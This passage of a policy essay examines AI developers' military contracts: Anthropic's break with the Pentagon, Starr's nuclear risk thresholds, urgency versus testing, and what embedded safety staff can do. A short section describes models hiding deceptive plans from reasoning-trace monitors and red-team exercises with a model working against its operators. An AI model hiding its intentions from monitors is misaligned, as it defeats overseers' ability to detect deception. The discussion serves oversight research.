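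A third possibility is that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it win defence work but gave it no leverage afterwards. The evidence for the lack of leverage is strong. Hegseth ridiculed the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", referring to a philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety research. The Pentagon then took on Reflection AI, which had neither a product on the market nor a safety record. The influence Anthropic kept came from what its models could do. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and the Pentagon needed months to remove it. By mid-April the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, and Amodei was discussing the model at the White House.

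The claim that Anthropic's reputation helped it get in is much weaker, because no public procurement record shows an official choosing the company for that reason, and xAI won the same contract without such a reputation. The change of government could also explain the events. Anthropic entered classified work under Biden, whose officials may have valued a cautious supplier, and fell out with an administration that distrusted the language of AI safety in general. Even so, this reading fits the events better than the other two. If it is right, premise 3 describes at most an advantage that lasted while the buyer cared about safety, and by 2026 the Pentagon's leaders were treating Anthropic's version of safety as a reason to distrust the company.

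## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said that the government should choose among lawful uses. Neither said what error rate would have been good enough. The second half of premise 6 concerns who should decide that. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers are now deciding how much risk is acceptable, "including number of deaths", and that this decision belongs to the public.

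### Starr's division of labour

They take both the principle and their distinction between risk tolerance and risk thresholds from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. By their account, Starr helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it.

In Starr's scheme, an analyst estimates how likely an accident is, how much harm it would do and what would reduce the risk. Society then decides, through its institutions, whether the benefits justify the risk. For a tool that suggests buildings to strike, the analyst might report that 1 suggestion in 200 is wrong and that reviewers catch 9 in 10 of those errors. Someone else has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. Starr regarded it as a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts make that decision themselves.

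Starr also described two scales for valuing harm. On the societal scale harm adds up, while on the individual scale each further day of disability is worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. *Risks of Risk Decisions* (Starr and Whipple, 1980) drew a similar contrast for the risk of death. Society can treat the harm as proportional to the probability of death, but for the person at risk it climbs towards infinity as death becomes certain.

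Suppose errors in a targeting tool kill ten civilians a year. If the errors fall at random across a region of 10 million people, each person's annual risk is one in a million. If they all fall in one valley with 1,000 inhabitants, perhaps because the tool misreads the local dialect, each person's annual risk is one in a hundred. The two cases are equal on the societal scale, but the valley case is far worse on the individual scale. An army that tracked only its total of mistaken deaths would overlook this difference. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies use a mix of both scales and that autocracies and armed forces rely too heavily on the societal one.

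### Starr's nuclear figures

As an example of a threshold, Khlaaf and Myers West quote two figures that Starr proposed for nuclear power stations. The upper bound was about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the risks that people normally accept in daily life. The design target was 0.1 deaths a year per million. The paper also prints both figures as powers of ten, and one of them is wrong:

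100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^-4, which matches the paper

0.1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^-7, which the paper prints as 10^-8.

The critics copied this mismatch from the original. It appears in the abstract of Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and the American nuclear regulator repeated it in a history published in 2025. The abstract also calls the target about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, but gives no figure for that risk. If natural hazards kill one person in a million each year, then 10^-8 is right and the 0.1 should be 0.01. If they kill ten in a million, then the 0.1 is right and the exponent is wrong.

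The error doesn't affect the critics' argument, but it does affect the margin between the target and the bound. Starr meant this margin to absorb uncertainty in the estimates, and it is either a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold, depending on which figure one accepts.

People in the valley would face a risk 100 times Starr's upper bound. That comparison has limited force, since he was writing about peacetime electricity and few people in a war zone are as safe as he required. He also made a lesser-known proposal that people living near a power station receive benefits in compensation, paid for as a cost of running it. This may apply better, because civilians in the valley carry the risk of another country's targeting software and get nothing from it.

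### Where the nuclear thresholds came from

Khlaaf and Myers West write that American safety thresholds came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts. The regulator's own account, NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes something narrower. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

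In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but left the Atomic Energy Commission to define it. For the next two decades officials approved reactors without putting a number on the risk, and until 1975 they had no method for doing so. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the expert advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical goals. The committee drafted a set the following year, although the NRC history calls choosing such criteria a "predominantly social and political task".

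The NRC consulted the public later. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years, and adopted the final goals in 1986. Under one goal, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, published by What is Nuclear, puts this limit at 5 in 10 million a year, which is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound.

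Starr is an awkward source to cite on the limits of an expert's role. In a 1970 letter, written when he was dean of engineering at UCLA, he insisted that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and was proposing a threshold for the utilities' own power stations. He also argued that owners, wanting to protect their investment, would often demand more safety than the public did. A frontier developer that publishes its own safety framework does much the same. The important difference is that the NRC had several rival proposals to consider and adopted its own goals.

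Starr and Whipple wrote that Congress had rarely defined an acceptable level of risk and usually told agencies to prevent "unreasonable" ones, so in practice a few people in agencies and on committees decided. Politicians could still overrule them, as when Congress prevented a ban on the sweetener saccharin because the public objected. In the same collection, Harry Otway and Detlof von Winterfeldt write that government and industry experts set early safety standards by agreement, until public groups forced their way into the process in the 1970s.

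The critics' history of nuclear regulation is therefore too flattering. Congress delegated the decision, experts drafted the goals, the public commented, and appointed commissioners settled the matter 32 years after the original law. Military AI in 2026 looks much like nuclear power before 1975, when officials accepted a risk that nobody had stated. But the nuclear process eventually produced a published draft that people could criticize and named officials who had to defend it. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable for frontier models.

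The precedent also doesn't cover sabotage, the risk an army would most need it to cover, because in war someone is always trying to make the system fail. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk.

### The cost of waiting

Defence officials have a good reply to this. Elected governments already accept risk on the public's behalf when they go to war, and they let commanders accept more of it in the field without consulting the public before each assault. Waiting also kills people, because a base without software to warn of drone attacks loses soldiers while testing continues. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), which favours stronger controls, gives a civilian example of the same problem: a self-driving car that needs a person's approval before it brakes in an emergency may cause a crash. The calculation should also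 include the extra danger if a rival adopts AI faster.

A simple comparison shows when this reply works. Suppose the drone-warning software would save 10 lives a month. In its untested state its errors would cost 4 lives a month, for example when a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft. Six months of testing would find enough faults to reduce that to 1. The army will need the software for 36 months from today. (All the figures are invented.)

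| Policy | First 6 months | Next 30 months | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then field | 0 | 30 × 9 = 270 | 270 |
| Field now, never test | 6 × 6 = 36 | 30 × 6 = 180 | 216 |
| Field now, test at the same time | 6 × 6 = 36 | 30 × 9 = 270 | 306 |

The best policy is to field the imperfect tool at once and go ahead with the testing, and the worst is to field it and cancel the tests. The losses from delay are therefore a reason to use a tool before testing is complete, but in this example they are not a reason to cancel the tests.

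The result would change if a new version removed the faults within 18 months anyway. Fielding the untested tool would then do at least as well as waiting. But a new version can have the same fault as the old one, and without tests nobody would know, so Hegseth's wish for new models within 30 days of release wouldn't necessarily help.

More generally, early fielding is worthwhile during the testing period if

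lives saved + lives lost to a rival's lead > lives lost to errors,

with each counted per month of delay. If the untested software's errors cost 12 lives a month instead of 4, it would do more harm than good on its own account. It would still be worth fielding early if each month of delay let a rival's lead cost more than 2 further lives. A large enough estimate for the rival can justify almost any tool, and it is the hardest of these numbers to check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains why: insurers can learn from thousands of similar cases, but each big strategic judgement is unique, and a threat that deterred somebody three times may fail the fourth.

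The Pentagon has not published how many lives frontier models save, how many are lost to their errors, or how much testing reduces those errors, so outsiders don't know. It hasn't published how long testing would delay deployment either, but that is easier to estimate and may be short. Once someone has collected the test cases, one person can rule out a 1% failure rate in about a week, so urgency is a weak reason to skip that test. Ruling out a 0.01% failure rate takes a hundred times as long, which makes urgency a much stronger objection to requiring it.

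Abiri describes an extreme version of the urgency argument, in which every extra month of speed is worth more than any risk that oversight could remove. He says it assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that racing ahead makes the country safer overall. He questions the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, and it can also support the case for speed, because if both sides have similar models, the army that puts them to use sooner may gain the only advantage left.

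Küsters and Conradie have a better answer. They argue that urgency did not rule out a review in the known targeting failures in Gaza and Iran. This is persuasive for the school in Minab, since the United States and Israel chose the date of their attack and could have checked the first morning's targets beforehand. (Küsters and Conradie also think it increasingly certain that Claude identified the school as a target, but later reporting has not established this.) They suggest a minimum review period before anyone can act on a model's recommendation. But they concede that such limits would put Western countries at a disadvantage unless rivals also accepted limits that others could verify.

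The comparison also has a moral weakness, because it treats soldiers saved and civilians killed as interchangeable, which is a pure case of Starr's societal scale. The laws of war forbid commanders to deliberately attack civilians, however many soldiers that would save.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for acceptable risk. They are right that a tool isn't safe just because it performs as well as a tired analyst. But a commander who has to choose between the tool and the analyst still has to compare them.

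### A supplier's red lines as a private veto

The Pentagon's supporters make the opposite charge, that Anthropic claimed a veto over lawful policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but the public cannot remove Dario Amodei. If a company can forbid a use because it thinks the law ought to forbid it, a few executives are making law by contract. The next supplier might write terms that forbid using its product in a war it opposes.

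This objection and the critics' complaint both hold that the people who build a technology should not decide what risks the public bears. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this principle to developers who sell models for military use based on their own tests, while the Pentagon applied it to a developer who said no. Khlaaf has been consistent, since she also told The Intercept that states should decide on a military's guardrails.

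If Starr's division of labour is applied strictly, Anthropic did not keep to the analyst's role. A supplier does part of the analyst's job when it says its model makes too many mistakes for use in a weapon. But an analyst would report how many mistakes the model makes and leave the decision to an official, whereas Anthropic gave no figure and kept the decision for itself. Its limit on mass surveillance fits the division even less well, because it rested mainly on rights.

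Anthropic's best defence is that declining to sell something is different from governing. The Pentagon had agreements with seven other suppliers by May 2026, so the refusal didn't stop it from doing anything lawful. This defence would weaken if the few companies able to train frontier models all insisted on the same limits. OpenAI's red lines covered the same subjects, though they restricted the Pentagon less.

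The Pentagon's claim to speak for the public is stronger than any company's, but it also has limits. The defense secretary demanded "any lawful use" in a memorandum, and Congress never voted on it. The public can hardly have accepted a risk when the contract is partly secret and the error rate is unpublished. An official who approves a tool under those conditions has legal authority to accept the risk, but this falls short of what Khlaaf and Myers West mean by democratic deliberation.

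The record also only partly supports the claim that developers have taken over the decision. Google DeepMind sets its own threshold for acceptable catastrophic risk. But for military uses, an official still approves the tool, even if developers' statements and advice influence the choice. On the public evidence, nobody has decided how many mistaken deaths are acceptable, although the systems are already in use.

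### Congress, the courts and outside auditors

The courts are unlikely to set a threshold for acceptable risk. The two rulings on Anthropic dealt with whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude a supplier, not with what error rate is acceptable in a targeting tool. Judges can hold officials to a standard that Congress has written, but they are badly placed to create one for the battlefield themselves.

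Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but its record is uneven. At a forum recorded in the U.S. Congress's *Risk/Benefit Analysis in the Legislative Process* (1980), former congressman Charles Mosher said he was convinced that votes in Congress would always be "more intuitive than logical". Representative John Anderson gave the example of a West Virginia senator who had pushed through an amendment lowering the crash speed car bumpers had to withstand from 5 miles an hour to 2.5. The lower standard favoured steel bumpers, which the senator's state made.

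Congress could follow the nuclear approach and, rather than choose the numbers itself, require the Pentagon to state how often a tool may fail at each job, then test the tool against that figure before relying on it. The figures for office work could be public, and those for targeting could go to the relevant committees in secret. A law would also last longer than a policy, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutory requirements. But legislation was not close in 2026, when Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI.

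The White House accord of 29 September 2026 offers another kind of check. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The group includes all four winners of the 2025 contracts, since xAI is now part of SpaceX, but not Palantir, which makes Maven. The commitments are voluntary.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Such standards concern how a company manages itself. They would not limit how many wrong buildings a targeting tool may suggest, and an auditor can't check a tool against a limit that nobody has set. Auditors could still help the official who has to approve the tool, for example by confirming that a developer ran the tests it cites and reported failures as well as successes.

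## The case for safety-focused developers taking part

An official who approves a military AI tool needs to know how it fails, and usually nobody knows more about that than the company that trained the model. The main reply to the co-option argument starts from this fact and runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces will use frontier models whatever any single developer decides.
2. A careful developer brings them better models, knowledge of how the models fail, and limits on use.
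3. If that developer stays out, a less careful one takes its place.
4. Military practice is therefore safer with the careful developer than without it.

The reply is mostly an objection to premise 6 of the co-option argument, the claim about harm. Even if developers gained their place in defence work through borrowed authority, their involvement could still leave soldiers and civilians better off.

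Developers have made most of these arguments themselves. When OpenAI announced its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it wrote that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" and that the country's defenders should have the best tools because the technology would bring new risks. Sam Altman made the point about replacement when employees questioned him about the deal at a staff meeting, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the company's safeguards. But he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", as The Times of India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall* reported. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff who opposed Google's deal that staying engaged with governments "will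 help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* summarises his memo, which the Financial Times reported.

### Who replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested the claim about replacement. xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" term shortly beforehand, but its model Grok was not a "wholesale alternative to Claude", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the break. Google followed in April and said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). The May agreements for classified networks brought in more companies. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight in all, including Oracle.

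Moving the work took longer. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) expected the Pentagon to need months to switch to a "more compliant rival". Amodei told CBS that military officers had said losing Claude would set them back six months, a year or more (transcript published by The Singju Post). On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". Michael is not a neutral judge, since he had led the fight with Anthropic, and neither speed nor popularity shows that a model is accurate.

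So other suppliers did step in. Whether they were less careful depends on what one compares:

| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Complete ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Limited monitor that Anthropic couldn't read |
| OpenAI | Ban where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs them in the cloud |
| Google | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
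| xAI | None made public | Not public |

PYMNTS quotes Google's wording from a report by The Information. The same contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Axios describes it as more permissive than OpenAI's. The companies that replaced Anthropic therefore accepted looser contractual limits. But OpenAI claims more technical control than Anthropic had, and nobody has published error rates that would show which company's model makes fewer mistakes on military work.

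The replacement claim also fits poorly with how Anthropic began classified work. It had served the military on classified networks since June 2024, and Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". OpenAI says it held back from classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. For much of that time, then, Anthropic was not keeping out a less careful frontier developer, and it may have led to classified use starting sooner. Another company might have started soon anyway, since Scale AI was adapting Meta's Llama for military planning by November 2024.

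The argument that a supplier would be replaced anyway is in tension with the argument that it can impose limits. If the Pentagon can easily replace a supplier, staying out achieves little, but threatening to leave also gives the supplier little leverage, so its limits last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them. If replacement is slow and expensive, the supplier has some leverage to defend its limits, but staying out would also delay the military's use of the technology. Anthropic's case fell somewhere in between. Replacing Claude took more than half a year, but the prospect of that delay was not enough to make the Pentagon accept two limits.

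Much also depends on what other careful developers do. Talks about putting ChatGPT on classified networks sped up during the dispute, according to Axios. Had OpenAI and Google both insisted on Anthropic's two bans, the Pentagon would have been left with Grok and whatever smaller developers could offer. Each of the three companies could truthfully say that its own refusal would change little, although a joint refusal might have changed a lot. OpenAI did ask the government to offer its terms to every developer and to settle with Anthropic, but by signing it gave the Pentagon less reason to settle. (A joint refusal might have failed too, since Hegseth had already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude.)

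### What alignment specialists can contribute

CNAS gives an example of a mistake that a specialist could prevent. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers sometimes find a plan to deceive the user there. An agency without a specialist might reject any model whose reasoning contained such a plan. Developers would then have an incentive to train their models not to write such plans down. That training can leave the tendency to deceive in place while removing the evidence testers use to detect it.

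Military work also complicates the usual aims of alignment training. Developers try to make models honest and helpful, but an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds secrets from users without clearance and may help deceive an enemy. The model must do this without becoming deceptive towards its own side. Developers with experience in alignment training are likely to have useful advice.

CNAS therefore wants national security agencies to have staff who understand alignment research. It also suggests giving experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby through the government's existing contracts with developers. This supports the participation argument up to a point, but the expertise CNAS wants is mostly the government's own. CNAS also notes in the same paper that developers have conflicts of interest and that competition discourages them from investing enough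 in alignment. It recommends that agencies use independent evaluators, buy from at least two developers, and run exercises in which a red team plays a model that is working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it.

### Seminars, exercises and embedded engineers

The contracts give developers several ways to pass on what they know, including the tabletop exercises and Google's seminars on "responsible AI". There, an engineer could warn a planner that a model tends to guess when a map is blurred, and the planner could add a check. But the session might only give the planner ideas for using the model more. According to The Intercept, the agreed briefings include case studies of "current or likely future frontier AI applications", which sounds fairly close to a product demonstration.

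OpenAI's amendment of 27 February goes further and places company engineers with the military. The engineers help government staff install and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. OpenAI also promised to keep security-cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", which could mean that they examine real requests or only that somebody calls them when a fault appears.

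Safety-focused developers that take part probably can't hold up an operation. Michael complained that officials would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for permission to make an exception to its red lines, according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon is unlikely to have given OpenAI a similar power a few months later. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that Altman told staff the department would listen to their technical expertise, but that "You do not get to make operational decisions".

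No public document shows that any of these arrangements changed a test. The court found that Anthropic only responded to feedback and requests during the Pentagon's evaluations of Claude. This kept the tests independent of the supplier, but it also meant testers benefited from Anthropic's knowledge only if they asked for it.

In the known cases, developers' involvement in deployment made models more useful rather than more restricted. Anthropic helped the CDC after its commercial model refused some prompts. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November 2026 exercise. There is no public example of a developer's staff persuading a military user to narrow or postpone a use. Such conversations may well happen, but the companies would have trouble proving it if the details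 were secret.

The strongest example of a changed rule is OpenAI's March amendment, which barred deliberate monitoring of Americans through purchased data. OpenAI could negotiate it because it already had a contract. However, it did so after a public backlash, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*), so the critics deserve some of the credit. OpenAI says it also got the Pentagon to drop the disputed phrase about "minimal refusal rates".

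Anthropic had less success in January, when Amodei's explanation of how its models fail did not move the Pentagon from "all lawful uses".

A company's knowledge is also useful only if the company consults the people who have it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned in March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". A Google researcher told Fortune that many of the company's staff didn't know about its Pentagon deal even after the company had signed it.

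### What suppliers can see

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. He replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

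He could say both things only because the limit is so broad. It requires a person to decide but doesn't require that person to have enough time or good evidence, and Anthropic has to take the military's word that a person decided. Amodei said that companies basically have to "leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". That is a defensible view of a supplier's role, but it greatly weakens the claim that a careful supplier's limits make targeting safer.

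The claim about expertise is also weaker because Anthropic can't learn from Claude's failures in war unless the Pentagon reports them. The company knows how Claude fails in its own tests, but the officers who use the model may know more about how it fails in military use.

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If a staff officer asks ChatGPT to rank 40 buildings by military importance, OpenAI's classifiers can check the request and the answer, but they can't detect whether an officer then spends an hour on each building or a program sends the list straight to a drone. Surveillance may be easier to catch because a request to follow named people through purchased phone records is suspicious in itself, though a classifier may not be able to determine whether those people are Americans.

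Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the contract's wording left room for lawful uses that the company's leaders might never hear about. She said leaders who didn't know about such uses would not be lying to their employees. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told critics of the deal that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". She has a point, since a model can refuse a request even if the user has never read the contract.

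Mulligan also wrote that the Pentagon was not asking OpenAI to change how its models behave. That is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI later told The Intercept, that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase about minimal refusal rates, though she may have meant only the negotiations over classified networks. Google's agreement to adjust its filters on request shows that a supplier can give up technical controls in negotiations as well as contractual ones.

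### Objections to relying on the supplier

A supplier that judges its own product has a conflict of interest. If an OpenAI engineer at a military headquarters notices that the model misreads handwritten coordinates, reporting the fault would help OpenAI fix it but would also give the headquarters a reason to switch to Grok. Hiring can add to the problem. OpenAI recruited Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who thought the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

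Developers can answer that aircraft manufacturers also send engineers to air bases, and that the armed forces deal with the conflict of interest by running their own tests. This is a good answer as long as the tests are demanding and the engineers' reports reach somebody who doesn't work for the supplier.

A careful supplier could also do harm by making officials too confident. Imagine that the replacement's model gets 5% of its answers wrong and the careful supplier's gets 4% wrong. If the army asks 1,000 questions a day in either case, the careful supplier prevents 10 wrong answers a day. But the presence of its safety researchers might encourage officials to use the model for jobs that nobody has tested, so that they ask 1,400 questions:

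replacement: 1,000 × 5% = 50 wrong answers

careful supplier: 1,400 × 4% = 56 wrong answers.

These figures are invented. The advantage disappears once the supplier's presence increases use by 25%, because 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The army also gets more correct answers, so the extra use may be worthwhile, but the error rate on untested jobs could easily be higher than 4%. Nobody has shown that embedded staff have this effect. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, similarly fears that "Type A" personalities in the military will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

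Another objection is that expertise in catastrophic risk is not expertise in weapons safety. A researcher who studies whether models scheme against their users may know nothing about firing arcs, or about how a tired crew reads a display. In The Intercept, Khlaaf cited the 2026 break-ins to question whether the developers are fit to help build guardrails at all. However, few weapons engineers know what happens when a developer trains a model to hide its reasoning. A hazard analysis of a targeting tool needs both kinds of specialist, with someone other than the supplier in charge.

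Supporters of participation can reply that outside critics have no access. Khlaaf can't measure how often a model mistranslates real intercepted calls, while a cleared researcher might see such mistakes every day. But that researcher usually can't publish them, and works for the company selling the model. Outsiders have also achieved something without access. Public criticism led to OpenAI's March amendment, and a journalists' lawsuit revealed the clause on embedded engineers. Evaluators can also have both access and independence. GAO's auditors and the Pentagon's own testers have no model to sell, and cleared outside evaluators of the kind CNAS recommends wouldn't either.

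### Records that would show an improvement

Congress has already created some processes that would leave a record of good advice from developers. According to CNAS, the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced systems. Intelligence agencies must set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified networks. If one of those standards barred testers from penalising a model for revealing a bad plan in its reasoning, and the file showed that a developer had suggested this, the developer would have made a real contribution. The Pentagon also planned a working group with developers and cloud companies, and that group could publish its recommendations.

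For the benefits that developers claim, the most useful records would be these:

| Claimed benefit | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better tests | Test plans from before and after a developer's advice, with the faults that only the new tests caught |
| Safer deployment | A dated decision to delay, narrow or stop a use because the developer's staff reported a fault |
| Effective limits | A breach that the supplier detected and the military then corrected |
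| Fewer mistakes | Lower error rates in units with embedded staff than in similar units without them |

The comparison of error rates would need a lot of data. Suppose the true rates are 4% without embedded staff and 3% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, testers would need about

7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

checked answers from each group. At ten minutes an answer, that is nearly 900 hours of checking per group, which the Pentagon could afford. The units would have to use the same model for similar work. It would also be best to assign the embedded staff at random, because commanders who ask for safety researchers may be more careful to begin with. The answers themselves could stay classified while GAO published the two error rates.
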